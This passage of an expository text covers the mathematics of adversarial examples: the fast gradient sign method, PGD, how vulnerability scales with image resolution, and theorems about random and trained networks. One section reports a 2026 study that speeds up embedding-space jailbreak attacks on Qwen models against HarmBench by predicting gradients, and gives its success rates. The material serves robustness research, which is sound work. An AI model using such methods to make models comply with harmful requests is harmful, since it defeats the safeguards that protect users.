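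Bolte and colleagues showed that such errors are rare. For a broad class of programs that includes nearly all neural networks, the backward pass gives the true gradient at almost every input, and the limit of 5 still holds when the program uses ReLU. They also proved that deciding whether a ReLU program has a slope at a given input, rather than a kink, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every such program. An attacker can ignore this difficulty because the search recomputes the slopes at every step, so an occasional wrong slope hardly matters.

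### Predicting the gradient instead

Because the backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for an evaluation, skipping it cannot change how an attack's computation grows with d. Skipping it can still save time for someone running thousands of attacks. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a guess at the gradient, based on the numbers inside a partly completed forward run.

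Ciosek and colleagues attacked language models, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. The attacker changes these numbers slightly so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Before attacking, they computed true gradients for sample requests with ordinary backward passes. They then used linear regression to find a formula that predicts the gradient at each token from the output of an intermediate layer. During an attack, the model runs only as far as that layer, and the formula gives the direction in which to change the numbers.

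The main test used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a one-step attack that moves every number by the same amount in the direction given by the sign of its slope. On the model Qwen3-4B, the attack made 5.1 attempts a second with exact gradients and 60.5 with predicted ones. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 12.6 to 6.8 per cent, but successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11, an increase of 532 per cent. Dropping the backward pass alone is unlikely to explain the twelvefold gain in attempts, so much of it probably comes from stopping the forward pass early.

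The predictions were rough. In a related one-step attack on another model, Qwen2.5-3B, they had the right sign for 61 per cent of the numbers in the gradient, compared with about half for guessing. The attack succeeded on 12.6 per cent of requests using these predictions and 6.1 per cent using exact gradients. A predictor fitted to a different collection of requests matched the true gradients less closely, but the attack using it succeeded on 20.7 per cent. Matching the true gradient more closely evidently doesn't reliably make a one-step attack more successful, at least when the attack with exact gradients is this weak.

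Exact gradients worked much better over several steps. After ten steps, the success rate on Qwen3-4B was 35.6 per cent with exact gradients and 3.9 per cent with predicted ones. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors in the predicted gradients build up from step to step. On a second collection, JailbreakBench, the one-step sign attack with predicted gradients succeeded on 4 per cent of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and on none for the other two models. With exact gradients, it succeeded on 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 6 per cent for each of the other two.

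Predicted gradients were more reliable when the attack tested the changes they were used to pick. In an attack that swaps whole tokens, Ciosek and colleagues used predicted gradients only to shortlist swaps, then ran the model to choose the best one. Success rates stayed about the same as with exact gradients, and successes per second roughly doubled wherever the attack worked at all.

The formula is specific to one model and one kind of request, and fitting it still takes backward passes. In the setup Ciosek and colleagues timed, fitting took about 2.5 to 4.5 minutes, so the method saved time only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacks.

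## One step against a linear classifier and against image networks of growing resolution

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score, whose sign decides between two labels. The gradient of the score is the same at every image, so an attacker needs to compute it only once to find the best possible change. Neural networks are not linear, but many are close enough to linear over short distances that a single step fools them too. On larger images, the change needed per pixel is usually smaller.

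### Three ways to find the signs

Suppose a linear classifier for the 224 by 224 photograph has d = 150,528 weights, each either +1/√d or −1/√d, about 0.0026 in size. The photograph scores 2, and the label changes if the score falls below 0. The attacker may raise or lower each input value by 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels.

Changing one value by 0.01 moves the score by 0.000026. But if the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount, the score falls by d × 0.01/√d = 0.01√d, or about 3.88. This takes the score from 2 to −1.88 and changes the label.

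If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the movements cancel. A sum of d random signs is typically about √d in size, so the score moves by about 0.01. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far, although both changes alter every value by the same amount.

The attacker therefore needs to know d signs. A random guess gets them all right with probability 2^−d, or about 1 in 10^45,313. Getting about 76 per cent of them right would be enough to bring the score down to zero, but the chance of guessing that many correctly is still below 1 in 10^8,685.

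An attacker who can see the score can do far better by testing the values one at a time. The attacker first evaluates the score with every value changed in an arbitrary direction, then reverses one change at a time, keeping each reversal that lowers the score. This takes d + 1 evaluations, the same number as measuring the slopes by finite differences. The same method worked against the badly designed cipher that gave partial credit.

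Testing values in groups can reduce the number of evaluations somewhat. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) cites a lower limit on evaluations for an attacker who learns only how many signs are right. Each answer is one of d + 1 possible counts, so it carries at most log2(d + 1) bits, and finding all d signs takes at least d/log2(d + 1) answers. The equal weights in this example make the score equivalent to such a count, so the limit for the photograph is about 8,750 evaluations. That is 17 times fewer than testing values one at a time, but the limit still grows almost in proportion to d.

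An attacker who has the gradient needs none of these tests, because the gradient of a linear score is the list of its weights. One evaluation and one backward pass give the sign of every weight.

| Image width and height | Input dimension d | Random guesses to get every sign, on average | Evaluations when testing values singly | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 10^925 | 3,073 | 1 |
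| 224 | 150,528 | 10^45,313 | 150,529 | 1 |
| 448 | 602,112 | 10^181,254 | 602,113 | 1 |

Partial credit lets the attacker find the signs one at a time, so the work grows linearly with d instead of exponentially. The backward pass finds all the signs at once, which removes the factor d as well.

### The fast gradient sign method

The slopes of a neural network's loss change as the image changes. For a small enough perturbation δ, though, the loss is approximately

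L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g_1 δ_1 + g_2 δ_2 + ... + g_d δ_d,

where g_i is the slope for value number i. If no value may change by more than ε, each term can add at most ε|g_i|. The attacker gets that much by moving every value the full ε in the direction of its slope's sign. The best perturbation for the approximate loss is therefore

δ = ε sign(g).

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) called this the fast gradient sign method. It uses one gradient whatever the value of d, and against a two-class linear classifier no other perturbation within the size limit raises the loss more.

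"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the one-step attack on MNIST's handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, which let each pixel change by up to a quarter of the full brightness range. This is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. A linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6 per cent of the original images and 99 per cent of the attacked ones. A linear classifier for all ten digits got 99.9 per cent of the attacked images wrong. A neural network built from maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

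These were small networks from the early days of the field. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones, and cut the error rate of a larger maxout network under attack to 17.9 per cent. Training on random changes of plus or minus 0.25 per pixel hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2 per cent. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training seldom includes a damaging one.

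The method also works on photographs, though less completely. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that one-step attacks on an ImageNet network produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making the budget 16 times larger added little to the error rate, as one would expect if the slopes measured at the original image poorly predict the network's behaviour further away.

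An attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested versions of the method on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Getting the signs right for only the 30 per cent of values with the steepest slopes was enough to make the networks misclassify about 70 per cent of images.

### Damage is budget times gradient

The best perturbation raises the approximate loss by ε(|g_1| + ... + |g_d|), the budget times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. If the budget instead limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best perturbation points along the gradient and raises the approximate loss by the budget times the gradient's Euclidean length.

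Each norm used to measure the budget has a matching norm for the gradient, called its dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, for small perturbations, the damage is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient.

| What the budget limits | Best way to spend it | Approximate rise in the loss |
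|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value | Change every value by ε, following its slope's sign | ε × sum of the slopes' sizes |
| Euclidean length of the change | Move along the gradient | ε × Euclidean length of the gradient |
| Sum of the sizes of all changes | Change only the value with the steepest slope | ε × size of the steepest slope |

The linear classifier's weights are ±1/√d, so their absolute values add up to √d and their Euclidean length is 1. With a per-pixel budget of 0.01, the attacker can move the score by up to 0.55 for a 32 by 32 image and 3.88 for the photograph. With a Euclidean budget of 1, the attacker can move it by up to 1 at either size. Larger images are therefore easier to attack on this classifier if the per-pixel budget stays fixed, but not if the Euclidean budget does.

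Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the typical change per pixel fixed, so the Euclidean budget grows as √d. They argue that this keeps the perturbation equally strong relative to the image. This is a reasonable choice for comparing resolutions, because a person would probably notice a given change in brightness about equally in two sizes of the same photograph.

The rule is only an approximation for networks, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with and without several kinds of defence. The share of images whose classification an attacker could change closely followed the average size of the gradient, almost regardless of the training method. In another experiment, with images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as at nearby points, so the rule would have underestimated the increase in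 the loss by about a factor of two.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the attack direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. This contradicts the claim that networks are exactly linear around an image. But the network's slopes can stay broadly similar across many pieces, and a one-step attack only needs them to do so for a short distance.

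Random perturbations do much less damage to both linear classifiers and networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proved that, to fool a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be about √d times as long as the best perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to networks whose boundaries between labels are nearly flat. For ImageNet photographs, the factor is about 400.

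Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who picks the best perturbation within m randomly chosen directions. This perturbation should be about √(d/m) times as long as the best one overall, so an attacker confined to 1 per cent of the directions should need one ten times as long. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measured lengths were 4 to 10 per cent above this prediction. Most small random samples of directions evidently contain a fairly short damaging perturbation, so the attacker does not need to find one special direction.

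### Why the damage grows as the square root of d

Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that if a linear classifier has d inputs and its weights have an average size m, changing every input by ε, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by εmd. They concluded that the damage could grow in proportion to d. This holds if m stays constant as images get larger, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that m normally shrinks.

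Before training, programmers usually set a network's weights at random. If the size of the weights did not depend on the number of inputs, a unit with more inputs would produce larger outputs, and the outputs would grow with each layer. To prevent this, the standard schemes make the typical weight proportional to 1/√d for a unit that reads all d input values. The damage is then proportional to ε × (1/√d) × d = ε√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth holds for many deeper networks with random weights, and tested experimentally whether it persists after training.

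A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 image, but under the corrected rule the same change per pixel moves the score only 7 times as far.

A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still show this growth. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a linear model that predicts a number from many weak clues. As the number of clues increases, the model's ordinary error falls to zero because the random errors in the clues average out. But if an attacker can change each clue by a fixed amount, the model's squared error grows in proportion to the number of clues, because the attacker can push them all in the same direction.

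### Enlarging small images

To isolate the effect of size, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10's images from 32 by 32 pixels to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel into a square block. The enlarged images contain no new information, but the largest have 64 times as many values as the originals. The convolutional networks they trained had the same number of weights at every image size and almost the same structure. On larger images, they spread each filter over a wider area so that it covered a similar part of the scene.

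After ordinary training, the sum of the slopes' sizes still grew in proportion to √d, as in the theory for random weights. The networks became more vulnerable as the images grew, although their accuracy on unaltered images did not change. The attack budget was 0.08 per cent of the brightness range, or about a fifth of one brightness level. An ordinary image file could not store such a small change, so the experiment measures the networks' sensitivity more than practical danger.

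Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 32 by 32 images that have been enlarged to 224 by 224 by turning each pixel into a block of 49 identical pixels. Ordinary gradient descent changes the classifier's weights only by adding multiples of the training images. Because the 49 copies are equal, training adds the same amount to all 49 of their weights in each colour and leaves any initial differences between those weights unchanged.

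These leftover differences don't affect accuracy, because they cancel on every enlarged image, but an attacker can exploit them by changing the copies independently. If each weight was initially set at random to +1/√d or −1/√d, changing each value by 0.01 can move the score by about 3.8 through the leftover differences alone. A penalty on large weights during training would gradually remove the differences, and averaging each block before classification would make them harmless immediately.

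Networks are more complicated than this, but another finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is consistent with it. Even without a defence, the slopes eventually became independent of image size on training images, but they kept growing as √d on test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large slopes they had before training.

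Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using images attacked with several gradient steps. Larger training perturbations made vulnerability rise less steeply with image size, and with strong enough training it no longer depended on size. Accuracy hardly changed at first and began to fall at about the point where the dependence was nearly gone. Adversarially trained networks with the same accuracy were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes, as if the images had first been shrunk back to 32 by 32.

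They also ran the experiment in the other direction, shrinking about 80,000 ImageNet photographs from 256 by 256 pixels. Ordinary networks again became more vulnerable as image size increased. After adversarial training, however, networks using the full-size photographs combined accuracy and robustness better than those using shrunken ones. Lowering the resolution as a defense can therefore remove detail that would have helped the network resist attack.

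### Real photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of shrunken images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They used three collections: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of food; and ResynthDB, where the task is to identify which of ten AI image generators made a picture. They reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side.

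They trained four kinds of network at each size and for each collection. Each kind had an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version, and two that first clean up the image, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise, for a total of 192 networks. Their attack climbed the gradient for up to 5,000 steps and stopped as soon as the label changed. They recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to change the network's label on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

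For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell by factors of about 6 to over 20 as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The total Euclidean length of the perturbation, calculated in the last two columns below, is the square root of d times the mean squared change. It did not fall, because the number of pixels grew 39-fold.

| Collection | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | Factor by which it fell | Euclidean length, 64 pixels | Euclidean length, 400 pixels |
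|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10^−4 | 4.3 × 10^−5 | 15 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10^−4 | 5.7 × 10^−5 | 6 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10^−5 | 3.1 × 10^−6 | 23 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

If a linear classifier's score starts equally far from zero at every image size, a change of the same Euclidean length always flips the label. The mean squared change per pixel therefore falls by a factor of 39 when the number of pixels rises by a factor of 39, as it does here. The most robust networks became vulnerable more slowly than this linear classifier as the number of pixels grew.

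Some individual networks became vulnerable faster as resolution grew. On ResynthDB, the mean squared change fell by a factor of more than 39 for seven of the 16 combinations of network and defence, so the Euclidean length fell too. For the adversarially trained version of MobileNet, a small network, the length dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. Comparing the best network at each size hides this, because a different network was best at 400 pixels.

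One of the four kinds of network uses CLIP, an image model that first resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the number of values entering the network never changes. The mean squared change for its undefended versions still fell by factors of about 6 to 26 as the pictures got larger, which a larger network input cannot explain. The extra detail in the larger pictures may contribute, or the attacker's greater freedom to make fine-grained changes.

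The adversarially trained networks for larger images may also have trained against weaker changes per pixel, which could account for part of the trend. Their training attacks took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that was the Euclidean length of each step, as is usual for this kind of attack, a training perturbation could be at most 2 units long at any resolution. Spread evenly, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by 0.018 in an image 64 pixels a side, but by only 0.003 in one 400 pixels a side.

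At 64 pixels, causing a particular wrong label required a mean squared change, averaged over the possible targets, about 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as causing any wrong label. At 400 pixels, the ratio fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but was 3.9 for ResynthDB.

The study measured distortion, not computing time, and does not report how many steps the attacks took, so it cannot show whether larger images need more. Within the limit of 5,000 steps, the attacks fooled every network on at least 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, at every image size. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps depends little on d, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size to make the attacks succeed.

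### Whether the data or the classifier is to blame

Some researchers have argued that vulnerability follows from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, whatever the classifier. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to the boundary of any region that fills half the space.

For example, suppose the images given to the linear classifier with weights of ±1/√d filled the d-dimensional box evenly, with every value drawn independently between 0 and 1. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.29, regardless of d. Because the weights have a Euclidean length of 1, an image's distance from the boundary equals the difference between its score and the threshold. If the boundary cuts the box in half, about 95 per cent of the images lie within 0.57 of it, whereas opposite corners of the box are 388 apart for the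 photograph.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that a boundary of any other shape faces a similar limit. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the box. Let U be the highest density of that class's images anywhere in the box, where a density of 1 means they are spread evenly. With a misprint corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the theorem gives a probability of at least

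1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

that a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within a Euclidean distance ε of an image with another label. For evenly spread images and ε = 1, this comes to 99.3 per cent. The formula does not contain d, but in a larger image the same length is spread over more values. In the photograph, a length of 1 amounts to 0.0026 per value, less than one brightness level.

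The theorem is informative only if U is not too large. But neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the box, and their density there is very high.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier can resist perturbations of length ε only if most images of at least one class fit into a volume that shrinks exponentially with d, at a rate set by ε. This condition is not sufficient, since two classes might occupy the same small volume. If the classes are concentrated in small regions that are also far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist, although the proof does not provide a way to train one.

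Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked the volume condition on their three collections. For each class, they found the directions in which its images vary most, built a box along those directions that contained all of them, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. A constant λ above zero means the volume shrinks exponentially with d. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially. The other two collections showed the same pattern.

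These boxes are too small for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to give a useful guarantee. The guarantee becomes informative only when the mean squared change exceeds roughly λ/π, which is 0.93 for VegSeed at 96 pixels. Turning a black image white is a mean squared change of 1, while the attacks in the study typically needed between 10^−6 and 10^−4.

The volume estimates are rough. To have more images than dimensions, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred or few thousand originals. For images 96 pixels on a side, d is 27,648, so there were often barely enough images, which tends to make the box too small. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply to the attacks they observed.

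They could not test whether the classes are far enough apart, because doing so is intractable for real images. The box around each whole collection also shrank, so much of the shrinkage comes from what all the images have in common and is weak evidence about the separation between classes. The results therefore remove one argument that vulnerability is inevitable, but they do not show that a robust classifier exists.

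Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that higher resolution should make classification easier, so if networks become more vulnerable, something is wrong with the networks. Their enlarged images strongly support this, because copying pixels adds input values without making the task harder.

Shafahi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about enlarged images, even though their theorem is the best-known argument that geometry is to blame. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b by b block, and proved that the Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b, so the change per pixel stays the same. Half of the proof is simple. A defender can average each block back into one pixel and use a classifier for the small images, and averaging shortens any perturbation by at least a factor of b. Ordinary networks still became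 more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weaknesses in training. With adversarial training, the length needed doubled each time the image width did, as the theorem predicts.

The kind of data can affect how easily a network is fooled, even when the number of input values is nearly the same. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's images, which are less tightly concentrated than the digits.

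Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) combine the two explanations in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. They compare the number of values in an image with the number of independent ways in which the images vary. For two-layer networks, they proved that a larger gap between these numbers does not affect accuracy on ordinary images but makes normally trained networks easier to attack in directions in which the images never vary. The leftover weights on copied pixels in the linear example have the same effect, because the data does not vary in some directions and ordinary training does not make the classifier ignore them.

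For enlarged images, the evidence suggests that training causes the growing vulnerability. For real photographs, the experiment by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues does not establish the cause. Shrinking a photograph from 400 to 64 pixels a side removes detail as well as pixel values, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

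## When one step is enough and when several are needed

A single gradient step works when the slopes at the original image still predict the loss at the end of the step. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, point out that geometric arguments can explain why damaging perturbations are so common, but not why attackers find them so easily. In networks with random weights, attackers find them easily because, as a series of theorems shows, these networks are so close to linear around a typical input that one step is nearly always enough. Training can make a network more curved, and the attacker then needs several steps.

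### A random two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) × [a_1 ψ(w_1·x) + ... + a_k ψ(w_k·x)].

The network has k hidden units. Unit j multiplies the d input values by its own list of weights, w_j, adds up the results and applies a fixed function ψ, such as ReLU. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each multiplied by a sign a_j of +1 or −1. The sign of the total determines which of two labels the network assigns.

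All the weights and signs are random, as in a network before training. Each weight has variance 1/d, so the list w_j has a Euclidean length of about 1. The input x has length √d, so a typical input value is about 1 in size.

The theorem concerns a single step along the gradient, in the direction that moves the network's output towards the opposite sign. With high probability, this step changes the label, and its length does not depend on the number of inputs, d. An input the size of the 224 by 224 photograph has a length of 388, so a step of length 2 changes it by about half a per cent.

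### Why the step works

The proof compares the size of the output, the length of the gradient and the curvature, which measures how fast the gradient changes as the input moves.

Each unit's output is about 1 in size. Because the signs a_j are random, most of the k outputs cancel, and their sum is typically about √k. Dividing by √k leaves an output f(x) of about 1.

The gradient is the sum of the weight lists w_j, each multiplied by its sign and by the slope of ψ at that unit, with the sum again divided by √k. The lists have length about 1 and point in unrelated directions, so their sum has length about √k, and dividing by √k gives a gradient of length about 1.

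To estimate the curvature, first suppose the input moves in a direction u chosen without looking at the weights. Each unit contributes about (w_j·u)², which is roughly 1/d. The random signs and the division by √k again cancel the effect of k, so the curvature along u is about 1/d. But the attacker may pick a much more curved direction. A d-dimensional space has so many directions that the largest curvature is about √d times the typical one, or 1/√d, apart from a logarithmic factor.

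Over a distance r, the gradient therefore changes by at most about r/√d, while its length is about 1. Suppose the output is 1 and the attacker takes a step of length 2. If the network were exactly linear, this would lower the output to −1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gradient changes by at most 7 per cent during the step when d = 784, as for an MNIST digit, so the output ends between −1.14 and −0.86. When d = 150,528, the gradient changes by at most about half a per cent, and the output ends within about 0.01 of −1.

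A larger input thus makes the one-step attack more accurate. Bubeck and colleagues present the theorem as confirming Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

ReLU needs a separate proof because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, where its curvature is undefined. This proof counts the units that switch on or off as the input moves. For a move of length 1 in a direction chosen in advance, the chance that a given unit switches is at most √(2 ln d / d) + 1/d, or about 1.3 per cent for the photograph. In a network with a million units, the input may cross thousands of kinks, entering a different linear piece each time, while nearly 99 per cent of the units keep the same slope.

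With ReLU, the direction a_1w_1 + ... + a_kw_k works for almost any input, because each unit is switched on for about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore doesn't need the gradient at the particular input.

### Limits on width

The theorem places conditions on k, the width of the network. For a smooth ψ, k must grow more slowly than exponentially with d. For ReLU, k must be at least about d(ln d)² and at most about e^(d^0.24), though Bubeck and colleagues say that a modified proof would allow any number below one half in place of 0.24. An earlier proof by Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham used many small steps and covered ReLU networks much narrower than d. Neither proof covers ReLU networks with widths close to d.

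These conditions are probably much stricter than necessary. The theorem for ReLU contains constants that the paper does not work out. If they were all 1, no width would meet both conditions until d reached about 2.4 million, far more inputs than an ordinary photograph provides.

In experiments, the attack worked at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues generated 100 random networks for each combination of d and k, and tested 100 random inputs on each network. With one hidden layer, and with d and k both above 50, a single step changed the sign of the network's output for every input. The length of the gradient and the smallest multiple of it that changed the sign hardly changed with d or k. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but the deeper ones needed larger d and k before every attack succeeded.

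### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves the one-step result for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth. The layers may differ greatly in width, but the narrowest layer's width must be at least a certain power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width. Everything the later layers receive has passed through the narrowest layer before them, so that layer's width limits how many directions the proof has to check.

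The perturbation is still proportional to the input's length divided by √d, but the constant of proportionality may grow exponentially with the number of layers. The result has to fail at some depth, because Bartlett and colleagues also showed that if the depth grows as a certain power of d, a random network can give almost the same output for every input, so that no perturbation changes the label and the network is useless as a classifier. They leave open how sensitivity declines between these extremes.

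Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width. They found the limit puzzling, because extremely wide networks learn about as well as moderately wide ones, and there was no obvious reason for them to be more robust. Earlier proofs had shown that the network is nearly linear in every direction around the input, but Montanari and Wu needed this only along the gradient, the direction the attacker moves in. This was difficult to prove because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. But the gradient reveals only a few combinations of the weights, so they could treat the rest as freshly drawn.

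Their result holds for two-layer and deeper networks and for almost any ψ used in practice. For the most general choice of ψ, the result is only that the chance of success approaches 1 as d and the width grow, with no rate given.

These networks are all fully connected, but image classifiers are often convolutional and reuse the same weights at every position. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proves that random convolutional networks also have damaging perturbations close to a typical input. One version of the proof rotates the list of numbers at every position of the image in the same way. If ψ is symmetric about zero, half of all such rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, and in high dimensions almost every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign. This argument shows that a damaging perturbation exists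 but doesn't provide a way to find it.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that one gradient step of constant length changes the sign of the network's output with probability at least 95 per cent. Their main task was to bound how much a random convolutional layer can stretch a signal. Weight sharing makes this manageable, because a convolution acts separately on each spatial frequency of the image, and each frequency involves only a small group of numbers.

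The theorem requires a fixed depth, a smooth ψ and layers that do not widen too quickly. Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU but did not prove one. The theorem also requires the count of numbers at each position, even in the input, to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. Real photographs fit this condition badly, because a colour photograph has three numbers per pixel at every resolution.

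### What changes after training

These theorems are about random networks, so they do not directly apply to trained ones. The closest extension concerns "lazy" training, in which a very wide network learns its task while its weights barely move from their random starting values. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that a single gradient step still fools networks trained this way, even when they are accurate on new data.

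In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained by following the gradient until the loss approaches zero. They did not assume that the weights stay near their starting values. Among the networks that give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side, this training tends towards those with small squared weights. They proved that this tendency leads to fragile networks even when robust ones exist.

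In the paper's example of the problem, there are d training points, and point i has the value √d in position i and 0 everywhere else. Half the points are labeled positive and half negative. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per training point and classify all the points correctly.

- In the robust network, unit j computes ReLU(2x_j/√d − 1). It gives 1 at its own point and stays off elsewhere until x_j reaches √d/2.
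- In the fragile network, unit j computes ReLU(x_j/√d). It also gives 1 at its own point, but at every other point it sits exactly at the kink, where the smallest increase switches it on.

The fragile network has smaller weights, so training favours it. To attack a positive point, the attacker adds 4/√d to each of the d/2 positions that belong to negative points. Each negative unit then contributes only 4/d, but together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The perturbation is 2√2 long, or about 2.8, for any d. In the robust network, no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes the label, which is 194 for d = 150,528.

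More generally, Vardi and colleagues proved that for a training set of m points, the perturbation needed has length at most about √(d/m) if both labels are reasonably common. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, works for every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it also works on any other two-layer network trained with the same objective on the same data.

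The proof requires the training points to be nearly at right angles to each other and not too numerous. If the points lie in random directions, it covers only about √d/ln d of them. The perturbation then has a length of roughly d^(1/4), which is about 20 for the photograph's d, compared with an input length of 388. The theorem extends to larger training sets if only a limited number of examples have the smallest output that training allows.

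Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the theorem's limit on the number of training points comes from the proof. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points, with d between 100 and 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still changed the predicted labels of all the points whose output was close to the smallest, and these made up at least 92 per cent of the training set. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The training labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. The theorem does not cover inputs outside the training set.

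It also doesn't guarantee that a gradient step finds the perturbation, which comes from a formula involving the whole training set. At a training point in the fragile network above, the opposing units are all exactly at their kinks, where standard software treats the slope as zero, so the gradient misses them. A tiny random nudge switches on about half of them, and following the gradient from there reduces the output to zero within a distance of about 3. The attacker loses nothing by starting slightly away from the original input, as attacks with several steps usually do.

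### Networks trained to resist one step

A single step is often enough to fool an ordinary network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one that classified 99.2 per cent of MNIST digits correctly. The fast gradient sign method, changing each pixel by at most 0.3, cut this to 6.4 per cent.

Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training with the one-step attack does not make a network robust when the budget is large. The attack produces a narrow range of altered images, and the network learns to handle those in particular, so an attacker who takes several smaller steps still finds errors. With a small budget, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step and several steps reach similar images, which makes training on one-step attacks more useful.

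Some damaging perturbations would even lower the loss if the gradient stayed the same as at the original image. A one-step attack can never produce such a perturbation.

The multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used is projected gradient ascent, better known as PGD, for projected gradient descent. It is an ordinary first-order search, except that it starts from a random point within the budget and uses only the signs of the slopes. One step is

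x_new = Π(x_old + α sign(g)),

where α is the amount by which every value moves and Π again stands for the return to the permitted region.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on this attack, using seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and keeping every value within 8 levels of its original. The network classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent after a one-step attack and to 45.8 per cent after 20 steps, so one step caused about three quarters as many extra errors as 20 steps did.

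### A limit on the number of steps

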